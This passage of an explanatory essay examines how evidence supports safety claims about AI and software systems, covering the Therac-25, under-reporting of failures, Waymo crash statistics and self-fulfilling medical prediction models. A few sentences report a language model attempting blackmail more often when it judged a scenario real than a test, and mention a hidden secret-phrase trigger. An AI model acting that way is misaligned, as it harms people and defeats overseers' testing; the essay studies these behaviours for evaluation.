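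If the developer checks the configuration after the first incident and finds it was right, that incident proves the system is unsafe. If it was wrong, the developer's belief in safety returns to 0.95, and the developer can correct the configuration and verify it. A safe system could not cause an incident with the correct configuration, so a second incident would prove the system is unsafe. Even if the check left a 1% chance of misconfiguration, a second incident would lower belief in safety from 0.95 to about 0.16.

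The developer should also ask whether the supposed fault would have caused the incident. The calculation assumed that a misconfigured test of a safe system was as likely to produce the incident as an unsafe system was. If the misconfigured test had a 0.05 probability of producing it, instead of 0.5, belief in safety would fall to about 0.28 after the first incident. Gershman argues that people tend to think of a few explanations that would make the observation almost certain, which is one reason their main beliefs survive. A vague suspicion that something was misconfigured should therefore protect a belief in safety much less than a specific fault known to cause incidents of this kind.

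### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine controlled by software, though not by AI. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how it gave patients massive overdoses on six known occasions between June 1985 and January 1987. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, falsely believed the machine was safe and repeatedly found other explanations for the accidents.

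| Accident | AECL's response |
|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | Told the hospital's physicist that the kind of fault he suspected was impossible |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | Suspected a faulty switch and modified the machines |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Said that neither the machine nor its operator could have caused the injury |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | Could not reproduce the fault and suggested an electric shock |
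| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Accepted that there was a software error after the hospital reproduced it |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | Found a different software error and later added independent hardware safeguards |

After the Hamilton accident, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the failure. They suspected the switches that signaled the position of a turntable to the computer. The turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam. AECL changed this part of the design and claimed that the new version was at least 100,000 times safer.

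The Yakima hospital's machine already had this modification when a patient developed reddened skin in parallel stripes. Leveson and Turner report that the staff did not know the cause and continued her treatment. When the hospital asked AECL, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused the stripes.

AECL's reply followed from its claim about the modification. Suppose AECL would have considered a machine fault and some other cause equally likely without the modification. If it believed the modification had made machine faults 100,000 times rarer, it would put the odds that the machine was to blame at 1 to 100,000. But AECL had never confirmed that the switch caused the Hamilton accident. Its unverified repair gave it a reason to dismiss the next incident, whereas in the earlier example, verifying the configuration would have made the next incident decisive.

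In March 1986, a patient at the hospital in Tyler received an overdose, and the screen showed "Malfunction 54". AECL told the hospital that the machine could not overdose a patient and that it knew of no similar accidents, although it had dealt with the Hamilton accident only months before. An independent engineering firm found no sign that the machine could give an electric shock, and the hospital returned it to use. A few days later, another patient received an overdose, and the same operator saw the same message.

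The hospital's physicist took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered selecting X-rays by mistake and quickly changing the entry to electrons. The machine produced X-rays by firing a powerful electron beam at a target, whereas electron treatment needed a far weaker beam and no target. If an operator corrected the entry within about eight seconds, while the machine was still adjusting its magnets, the software could miss the change and leave the settings in a dangerous combination.

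With practice, the physicist and the operator could produce Malfunction 54 whenever they wanted. AECL's engineers could not at first, until the physicist told them they had to type quickly. AECL could then see the fault on its own equipment. No patient was involved who might have reacted unusually, and there was no need to suppose an electric shock.

Even then, AECL only partly changed its view. It accepted that the software contained this error and told hospitals to disable the key operators used to go back and edit an entry. The January 1987 accident had a different cause, a counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass and made the software skip a safety check. The following month, the US and Canadian regulators recommended that hospitals stop routine treatment with the machine. AECL eventually added hardware that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

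Leveson notes in a later account, *Medical Devices*, that there was never an official investigation and that only partial information about the software's development is available. The documents show what AECL told hospitals and regulators more clearly than what its engineers privately believed.

Leveson and Turner argue that fixing individual bugs was the wrong way to make the Therac-25 safe. AECL could fix each bug correctly and still be too confident in the rest of the software. The hospital in Yakima recognised the striped burn of December 1985 as an overdose only after it learned from the later accidents how the machine could cause one.

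## What a record without incidents shows

AECL received reports of overdoses and found other explanations for them. The people who judge an AI system may receive no reports. The lack of reports should reassure them a great deal if an unsafe system would almost certainly have produced one by now, but very little if it would probably have produced none.

### The weight of silence

Suppose an unsafe system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and a share r of its failures reaches the people who judge safety. Each use then produces a report with probability pr. If the uses are independent, the probability of no report in n uses is

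(1 − pr)ⁿ ≈ exp(−npr)

An unsafe system would produce npr reports on average. If a safe system never fails and nobody files false reports, it produces no reports with probability 1. The absence of reports therefore favours "safe" by a likelihood ratio of exp(npr).

For example, a regulator gives odds of 9 to 1 that a medical chatbot is safe. An unsafe one would recommend a dangerous dose once in 100,000 uses. After a million uses, the regulator has received no reports. If every failure leads to a report, an unsafe chatbot would have produced ten reports on average, and its chance of producing none would be about 1 in 22,000. The odds that the chatbot is safe rise to about 200,000 to 1.

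If only 6% of failures lead to a report, an unsafe chatbot would have produced 0.6 reports on average, with a 55% chance of producing none. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.8, and the odds that the chatbot is safe rise to about 16 to 1. A regulator who wrongly assumes full reporting puts the chance that the chatbot is unsafe at 1 in 200,000, when the evidence supports about 1 in 17. With 6% reporting, the regulator would need almost 17 million uses without a report, rather than one million, to justify that confidence.

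A chatbot that fails occasionally may still count as safe. If a safe chatbot fails with probability p₀, the likelihood ratio becomes exp(nr(p − p₀)). When p₀ is half of p and every failure leads to a report, a million uses without a report raise the odds that the chatbot is safe to about 1,300 to 1 instead of 200,000 to 1.

The regulator may not know the reporting rate. Suppose it thinks that 90% and 1% are equally likely. Putting the average, about 45%, into the formula would give odds of about 850 to 1, but this is a mistake. The regulator should average the two probabilities of silence, not the two reporting rates:

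(exp(−9) + exp(−0.1)) / 2 ≈ 0.45

The odds then rise only to about 20 to 1, because an unsafe chatbot is quite likely to have a record without incidents if almost nobody reports its failures.

Doubts about reporting also limit how much evidence of safety a record without incidents can provide, however long it is. Suppose there is a 5% chance that reports of a certain failure never arrive, perhaps because nobody connects the patients' illness with the chatbot. An unsafe chatbot then has at least a 5% chance of never being reported, so the likelihood ratio can never exceed 20 and the regulator's odds can never exceed 180 to 1. For the hospital whose chatbot harmed patients at other clinics, r was zero, so the lack of reports was no evidence of safety.

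Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that people can come to rely on an AI system faster than the evidence warrants, because each satisfactory use encourages them and severe failures may be too rare to correct them. They call the gap between reliance and evidence "calibration debt", but did not measure it. This gap would also grow for a regulator who overestimates the reporting rate, even one who follows Bayes' rule.

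### How many failures people report

Some of the best estimates of reporting rates come from medicine, where regulators rely partly on doctors and patients to report harmful reactions to drugs. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that used intensive data collection to find reactions, then checked how many had reached the ordinary reporting scheme. A median of 94% had not, which gives the 6% in the example. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%, so reporting rates between 2% and 18% were common.

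People did not consistently report serious drug reactions more often than other reactions. In five general-practice studies, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% overall and 80% for the more serious ones. But in five of the eight hospital studies, the median was 95% even for serious reactions. In 19 studies that each looked for one serious reaction to a particular drug, the median was 85%.

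Later estimates vary even more. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2017) compared the number of reactions reported to the US drug regulator with the number expected from how often doctors prescribed each drug. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the share reported ranged from about 0.01% to 44%, depending on the reaction. For some other drugs it exceeded 100%, which suggests that the expected numbers were unreliable.

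*The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (Miller et al., 2020) studied anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after seven vaccines. VAERS, the US reporting scheme, captured 13% of cases after the ordinary influenza vaccine and 76% after the 2009 pandemic influenza vaccine, possibly because doctors watched the pandemic vaccine more closely.

The table applies some of these rates to the chatbot example, with prior odds of 9 to 1 and a million uses without a report.

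| Share of failures reported | Source of the rate | Odds that the chatbot is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Assumption of full reporting | About 200,000 to 1 |
| 76% | Anaphylaxis, pandemic influenza vaccine | About 18,000 to 1 |
| 13% | Anaphylaxis, ordinary influenza vaccine | 33 to 1 |
| 6% | Median for drug reactions | 16 to 1 |
| 2% | Lower end of the middle half of estimates | 11 to 1 |

The odds for the same reaction differ by a factor of more than 500 between two influenza vaccines, so a regulator cannot safely assume that similar products have the same reporting rate. Even in medicine, the rate is often unknown. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, which covers 2012 to 2021, notes that no current estimates of under-reporting exist for Germany.

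Reporting rates for AI systems could be higher or lower than for drugs. A chatbot's operator can keep every answer it gives, whereas nobody records everything a drug does in a patient's body. But a patient who follows wrong dosing advice may never find out it was wrong. A hospital could estimate its own rate as the drug studies did, by having pharmacists check every answer in a random sample and count how many of the errors had been reported.

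### The rule of three

The regulator in the example compared two failure rates. It might instead want to know how high the rate could be, given a clean record. If n independent uses have led to no failures, the highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a record is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n this is −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A million uses without a failure therefore put an upper bound of about three in a million on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. This means that if the rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. The probability that the rate is below the bound is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on the regulator's prior.

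If only a share r of failures leads to reports, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(nr). At 6% reporting, a million uses without a report are consistent with a failure rate as high as one in 20,000. The unsafe chatbot fails once in 100,000 uses, which is well below that bound, so the record does not rule out such a system.

Showing that the failure rate is below p takes about 3/p uses without a failure. A system that failed at rate p would fail three times on average in that many uses. If one failure would be a disaster, gathering this evidence exposes users to the danger it is meant to rule out.

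### Limits for very rare failures

A common target for the most critical functions of aircraft control software is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With a thousand copies running at once, it would still take 340 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concluded that statistical testing cannot establish reliability at this level.

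They also rejected the shortcut of testing two programs separately and multiplying their failure rates. Suppose two teams write separate programs for the same task, and the aircraft is in danger only if both fail. If each program fails once in 30,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. Testing each program separately would take 100 copies about five weeks. But different programmers may make mistakes in the same difficult places, so the failures may not be independent. To verify independence at such low rates, testers would have to run the pair together for about as long as the test they had hoped to avoid. A hospital also assumes independence when it multiplies the failure rates of its chatbot's filter and its pharmacist.

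Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, using Bayes' rule. If a learner begins by treating all failure rates as equally plausible and then observes t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is

t / (t + s)

After ten years without a failure, the chance of another ten without one is therefore only 50%. The learner could look less than four days ahead with 99.9% confidence that no failure would occur. A learner with good reason to expect a low failure rate from the start could be more confident. Littlewood and Strigini asked whether evidence about how engineers had developed the software could provide such a reason. They found that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to support a claim of only one failure in a billion hours.

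Popular AI systems accumulate use much faster than aircraft do. A chatbot that answers 100 million questions a day would reach three billion in a month. If people reported only 6% of its failures, supporting the same bound of one failure in a billion uses would take 500 days without a report. That is feasible if the chatbot and the questions stay much the same.

### Where the miles were enough

Some failures are common enough for ordinary use to provide strong evidence about them. Crashes by driverless cars are an example, because even good human drivers crash fairly often. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's taxis drove with no one in the driver's seat. It compares the taxis' crashes with those of human drivers in the same places, on similar roads and in similar vehicles.

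Waymo's taxis had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers (confidence interval 87% to 99%), and 91% fewer intersection crashes in which an airbag inflated (76% to 98%). Their overall rate of crashes with suspected serious injuries was also significantly lower, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent than for human drivers.

This was the company's own research, but an independent study points the same way. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police than human drivers did. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles,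 according to Collision Repair Mag, a trade publication. At that rate, they would have had about 203 crashes in 50 million miles. Chance alone could not plausibly explain a difference this large.

The results for individual cities are less certain. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles. Human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would change the Austin result substantially.

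These studies had to deal with reporting rates too. If operators report a share r₁ of their cars' crashes and human drivers report a share r₂ of theirs, then

observed ratio of crash rates = true ratio × r₁ / r₂

The US road safety regulator estimates that people fail to report about 32% of crashes that cause injuries, whereas operators of driverless cars have to report even minor crashes. If operators report every crash, a driverless car that is exactly as safe as a human driver would appear to have 47% more injury crashes. Under-reporting of human crashes therefore makes the AI system look worse in this case. Kusano and colleagues corrected for this by adjusting the human injury figures upwards. Teoh and colleagues instead read the operators' descriptions of 736 crashes and counted only the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported.

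Insurance claims provide a further check, because people file them for different reasons than they report crashes to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study in which Waymo vehicles, over 25.3 million miles, had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. Compared with human drivers of recent models with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

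The evidence on deaths is weaker. The data that Teoh and colleagues studied contained no fatal crashes, but by the rule of three, 50 million miles without one are consistent with a rate of up to six per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) put the rate for US drivers at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher, and more if any deaths occurred.

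Waymo has since come close to that distance, reporting 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. These are the company's own figures, but the number of events is large enough to be informative, with about 3 crashes where the human rate would predict about 58.

Most other operators publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Substituting a different mileage figure can be misleading. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided incidents from a public database by miles driven in California and obtained 1.67 incidents per million miles. It cautions that some of the incidents happened elsewhere, and that the database includes near misses and software faults that no driver would report to the police.

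Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers had, which did not require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between about a fifth and a little over half of the human share. The comparison covers every operator that files reports, but it cannot show whether any of them crashes more or less often than human drivers do.

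Jang used a language model to classify the operators' written accounts and found that some left out important facts. In 7.5% of crashes with a recorded injury, the account never mentioned the injury, so the model classified the crash as one that no reasonable person would have reported. Its classifications also tended to reflect the operator's point of view. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 that way. People who rely on software to read incident reports may therefore miss failures already recorded in their files.

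### Forecasting from a smaller sample

Before release, a developer may have only a few thousand test questions, while users will ask millions. If the chatbot passes every test, the rule of three gives only a weak bound on its failure rate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) got more information from each question by estimating the probability that it would produce a certain harmful answer. Developers can estimate this by asking the same question many times. For a specific answer, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of that answer, even if the model never gives it.

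Most questions have a negligible probability, so the risk comes mainly from the few with the highest. Jones and colleagues found that these highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of questions grows. If Q(p) is the share of questions whose probability of producing the harmful answer exceeds p, then for the riskiest questions

ln Q(p) ≈ a − b × (−ln(−ln p))

where a and b are numbers that the developer estimates from the sample. On a graph of ln Q(p) against −ln(−ln p), the riskiest questions lie close to a straight line, which the developer can extend beyond the sample.

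Suppose a developer tests 1,000 questions. One in ten has a probability of at least 10⁻⁹ of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest has a probability of 10⁻³. One question in 1,000 is a hundred times rarer than one in ten, and the exponent is a third as large. If the pattern continues, making the questions another hundred times rarer will divide the exponent by three again, so the riskiest of 100,000 questions would have a probability of about 10⁻¹. The developer could then expect a user to meet a question with a one in ten chance of producing the harmful answer, even though it might well have seen no harmful answers in the tests.

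Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger samples of questions, including some that asked for help with dangerous chemistry. The forecasts remained useful for up to a thousand times as many questions as the developer had tested. The method assumes that users' questions resemble the test questions and that the line stays straight beyond the sample. A chatbot that gave the harmful answer only when it received a secret phrase would break the second assumption, because none of the test questions would make that answer more likely. The developer also has to know which harmful behaviour to look for.

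### More use without more evidence

In the silence formula, n should count only the uses in which the system could have failed in the way that concerns the learner. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice only to patients who take two particular drugs together, and one question in 100,000 concerns such a patient. A million uses include about ten relevant ones. Even if someone checked all ten and found no failures, the failure rate for these patients could still be as high as 26%. If no such patient has ever used the chatbot, the likelihood ratio is 1, no matter how many other people have used it.

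The IIHS comparison, for example, left out freeways because Waymo's driverless taxis did not use them during the study period, so its 50 million miles are not direct evidence about freeway crashes. Updates can cause a similar problem. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against assuming that evidence about one version of a system still holds after a material change. A developer that counts every use since release may be including many from before such a change.

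Even a large number of tests may also reveal little about ordinary use if a system acts differently when it recognises a test. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) found that one language model attempted blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was being tested.

A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that people who estimate such risks from history will therefore underestimate them. In their simplest model, a catastrophe happens with probability P, and if it happens, observers survive with probability Q. Among the possible histories that still have observers, the share with a catastrophe in them is

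PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this share is 9%. If nobody could survive the catastrophe, the share is zero whatever P is. All observers would then see a history without such a catastrophe, whether the risk was high or low. On this view, the likelihood ratio is 1, so a clean record is no evidence that the risk is low.

The main objection is that observers also know that they have survived, which was less likely if the risk was high. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) rejects the claim that the historical record is biased in this way. If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 37%; if it is 0.01%, the chance is 99%. Survival is 2.7 times as likely at the lower risk, so it is evidence for that risk. The philosopher John Leslie compared such cases to that of a prisoner who faces fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could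 not have observed his own death, but he still has reason to suspect that they missed on purpose.

The two sides disagree about whether observers should treat their own existence as evidence or take it for granted before they look at the record. If the objection is right, survival is evidence of safety, but only weak evidence over a short period. Language models have been in wide use for only a few years. If they posed a 1% risk of extinction each year, the chance of surviving five years would be 95%, so five years of survival would favour "no risk" by a factor of only 1.05.

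## Deployed systems whose effects confirm their predictions

The fifth premise of the argument for monitoring is that an AI system's effects do not themselves produce evidence that agrees with what people believe about the system. Forecasts can violate this premise because people act on them. If software predicts that a patient will die and doctors therefore withhold a treatment, the patient may die for lack of it, and the forecast will look correct in the record.

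This differs from a self-confirming belief that nobody tests. The delivery robot's belief about the corridor does not affect the corridor, so an engineer who goes to look can see that it is clear. But anyone who checks on the patient will find that the software was right. The AI system's forecast is accurate, and the people who judge the system hold the false belief if they conclude from this accuracy that the system is safe to use.

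*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a forecast can also fulfil itself without changing the outcome. A patient whom no treatment could have saved may still die because doctors withdrew treatment in response to the forecast. Doctors see a predicted death whether or not treatment would have saved the patient, so they cannot tell from the death whether it would have helped.

### An accurate forecast that does harm

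*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to limit it to the patients likely to live longest. Researchers train a model on past records to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre is now withholding it from the patients who would have benefited.

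The centre then checks the model's discrimination, which is how well its forecasts separate patients who survive from patients who die. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

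To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that half of 1,000 patients have slow-growing tumours and 70% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with radiotherapy and 20% without. When a model makes only two different forecasts, the AUC is

(share of survivors who had the better forecast + share of deaths that had the worse forecast) / 2

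While the centre treats everyone, this is (350/550 + 300/450) / 2, or about 0.65. After the change it is (350/450 + 400/550) / 2, or about 0.75.

| | Centre treats everyone | Centre treats only slow-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 350 of 500 | 350 of 500 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| Overall survival | 55% | 45% |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

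If the centre monitored only the AUC, it would see the forecasts improve while 100 more patients in every 1,000 died within six months.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes than before. Their main theorem concerns two groups of patients. Before deployment, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group with the higher forecast, and the mix of patients stays the same. Under these conditions, some models are both harmful and self-fulfilling. These include every model that leads doctors to withdraw a treatment from patients with a poor outlook, if the treatment was helping them and does not harm the other group. This is true however accurate the model is on past records, so a successful validation study before deployment offers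 no protection.

A rising AUC can also be good news. It rises when the two groups' outcomes move apart and falls when they move closer together. Whether either change is good depends on which group's treatment changed. Under the theorem's assumptions, the people judging the system could work out the direction as follows.

| Treatment before | Treatment now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
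| Everyone | Only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Only patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Only patients with a poor outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Only patients with a poor outlook | Harm | Benefit |

For example, suppose doctors start giving a heart drug to high-risk patients who were previously untreated. If the drug works, these patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's, and the AUC falls. If the hospital mistakes this drop for a fault, it might withdraw a system that was saving lives.

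To see whether the harmful cases required unusual conditions, van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated outcomes for many combinations of group size, difference in outlook and treatment effect. They kept only the combinations in which the treatment helped on average. Models that were both harmful and self-fulfilling appeared at various treatment effect sizes, including when the two groups responded similarly, and some raised the AUC by more than 0.1. Because the populations were artificial, the results do not measure how often this happens in hospitals.

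### What calibration reveals

The second common check is calibration. A model is calibrated if 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive, and likewise for every other forecast. The cancer model's forecasts of 70% and 40% were calibrated on the old records. After the centre acts on them, only 20% of the patients with a 40% forecast survive. A calibration check would therefore have detected a change that looked like an improvement when judged by AUC.

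Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved more generally that, in their setting, if a model is calibrated both on the old records and after deployment, deploying it has not changed any group's average outcome. Each group's treatment either stayed the same or changed without affecting the outcome.

The theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts, so their conclusion that such a model is useless for treatment decisions goes too far. If the centre had stopped treating the slow-growing tumours instead, survival would have stayed at 70% and 40% and the forecasts would have remained calibrated, but 500 patients would have avoided the side effects.

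Poor calibration after deployment is not necessarily a sign of harm either, because a model can be what Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) call a "victim of its own success". Their paper, *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describes software that warns when a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is about to develop low blood pressure. Suppose the software gives 100 patients a 50% risk, and doctors respond by giving them fluids and hydrocortisone. If only 20 then develop low blood pressure, the software seems to have exaggerated the risk, although its warnings may have protected 30 patients.

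### Retraining on the results

When forecasts no longer match outcomes, developers commonly retrain the model on newer data. The retrained cancer model would predict 70% survival for slow-growing tumours and 20% for fast-growing ones. Its forecasts would be calibrated again, and the centre would have no further sign of trouble. But 20% of untreated patients with fast-growing tumours would survive whether radiotherapy did nothing for such patients or doubled their chances, so the likelihood ratio between these hypotheses is 1 for every new observation. The centre could distinguish them only by using the older records, in which treated patients did better.

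Balcarcel and colleagues give a similar hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital reserves ECMO for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they do not receive ECMO and they die. When developers retrain the model on the next five years of data, its prediction falls to 0%. Meanwhile, ECMO technology may have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital would not find out.

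Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of forecasts that influence what they predict. Let θ stand for the numbers that define a prediction model, D(θ) for the distribution of the data that results from using it, and ℓ(z; θ) for its error on an observation z. A model is performatively stable if no other model would fit the data it produces any better:

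θ_stable minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ_stable)

Retraining a stable model therefore just returns the same model.

One of their examples is a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose a group's default rate is 10% plus half the rate the bank predicts. If the bank first predicts 10%, it will observe 15%. If it then predicts 15%, it will observe 17.5%. With further retraining, the forecast approaches 20%. At that point it is stable and exactly right, but it also causes half of the defaults.

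Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

where ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum, and β measures how strongly the slope of the error responds to changes in the data or the model. In the bank's case, with squared error, ε is 0.5 and γ/β is 1.

Decisions that depend on a threshold can violate this condition, because a small change in the forecast can change the treatment completely. Retraining may then never settle. The retrained sepsis model would predict a 20% risk of low blood pressure for its patients, doctors might stop treating them, and the rate would return to 50%. The next version would predict 50%, and doctors would start treating them again.

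A threshold can also create more than one stable model. Suppose the cancer centre gives radiotherapy only to patients whose predicted survival is above 30%. If the model predicts 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours, they are treated and 40% survive. If it predicts 20%, they are not treated and 20% survive. Both models are stable and calibrated. Suppose the centre estimated the survival of treated patients from only 20 cases. There is a 25% chance that six or fewer of them survived, in which case the centre would withhold treatment from later patients. Its estimate would be too low by chance, but the later patients' deaths would appear to confirm it.

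### Stable, accurate and still poor

Perdomo and colleagues distinguished stability from performative optimality, which means having the lowest average error on the data that a model produces. They proved that stable and performatively optimal models are close together if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the error function is well behaved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that in other cases a stable model can be the worst one available.

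One version of their construction uses a model that consists of a single number θ between −1 and 1. Using the model moves the data to z = 0.75θ, and its error is θ²/2 − θz. (The error can be negative, and lower is better.)

1. At θ = 1, the data are at 0.75 and the error is −0.25, the lowest that any model can achieve in use.
2. On those data, θ = 0.75 would have an error of about −0.28, so the developer retrains the model and adopts it.
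3. The data then move to about 0.56, and the new model's actual error is −0.14, which is worse than before.
4. The developer retrains again with the same result, and θ approaches 0, where the error is 0, the highest possible.

Each retraining appears to improve the model when measured on the data available at the time. The error function is artificial, but the example shows that a model is not necessarily good just because retraining has stopped changing it.

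Choosing the performatively optimal model would not protect patients either, because performative optimality is defined by prediction error, not welfare. In the cancer example, a calibrated forecast for fast-growing tumours has an average squared error of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 if the centre treats them and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if it does not. The harmful policy has the lower error because withholding treatment makes the patients' deaths easier to predict. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that accurate forecasts of social events are always achievable, however the forecasts affect the events, but found that they are often undesirable.

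Much of the later technical work has tried to make retraining settle more reliably. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews methods that include slowing the changes between versions, using results from several earlier rounds of training, and protecting under-represented groups. The first two could help the sepsis model stop cycling, but a hospital could not use them to find out whether the point where the model settled was good for patients.

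### Patrols and the crimes they find

A prediction can also produce its own evidence by changing what people record. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied software that uses crime records to decide where police should patrol. Some of those records come from patrolling officers, who discover crimes only in the places they visit. Ensign and colleagues modelled this with an urn of coloured balls, red for area A and black for area B:

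1. Each day, an officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour.
2. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

The share of red balls is the software's estimate of area A's share of crime. Suppose both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. In the long run, area A's share of patrols is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. The chance that one of the two areas ends up with more than 90% of the patrols is one in five.

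If an officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in area A and 11% in area B, area B eventually receives practically all the patrols. But in an urn model that starts with one ball for each area, police would typically have to discover billions of crimes before area B's share of patrols reached 90%, so in a real city early luck would matter more than the small difference in crime.

The imbalance grows much faster if the software deletes old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of daily drug crime, and gave each record a 1% chance of being deleted each day. The district with more drug crime should have received 57% of patrols, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 days. They also simulated PredPol, a commercial policing program, whose predictions fluctuated widely and did not settle at the correct shares.

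Crimes that residents report are less of a problem, since residents can call the police regardless of where officers patrol. When reported and discovered crimes count equally, the formula in Ensign and colleagues' paper puts the busier Oakland district's share at about 60%, close to the correct 57%. This assumes that residents of both districts report crime at rates that match the true crime rates, and under-reporting could easily make that assumption false.

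Ensign and colleagues also found a way to correct the data on discovered crimes. Suppose 90 of 100 patrols go to area A and 10 go to area B, and one patrol in ten discovers a crime in each area. The police will find nine crimes in A and one in B. The correction keeps each record with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols, so it keeps 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B. On average, this leaves 0.9 crimes for each area, which matches their equal crime rates. In the simulations, the corrected urn approached the true shares of crime, and PredPol's predictions fluctuated around them without any change to the program.

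The correction works only if there are at least some patrols in every area, because weighting cannot make up for records that do not exist. The cancer centre has the same problem once it stops treating fast-growing tumours altogether. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced, and learning from patients who were treated despite a poor forecast. This could help if doctors sometimes override the software, but they probably do so for patients who seem stronger than the forecast implies, and those patients might have lived longer anyway.

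### Comparing outcomes with and without the system

Evaluators of the cancer model need to know what would have happened to the same patients without it. They can estimate this from similar patients whose doctors do not use the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which caregivers have access to the model and compare average patient outcomes between the two groups. In the illustrative example, the trial would show survival of about 45% with the model and 55% without it, so evaluators would see that the model lowered survival despite the rise in AUC.

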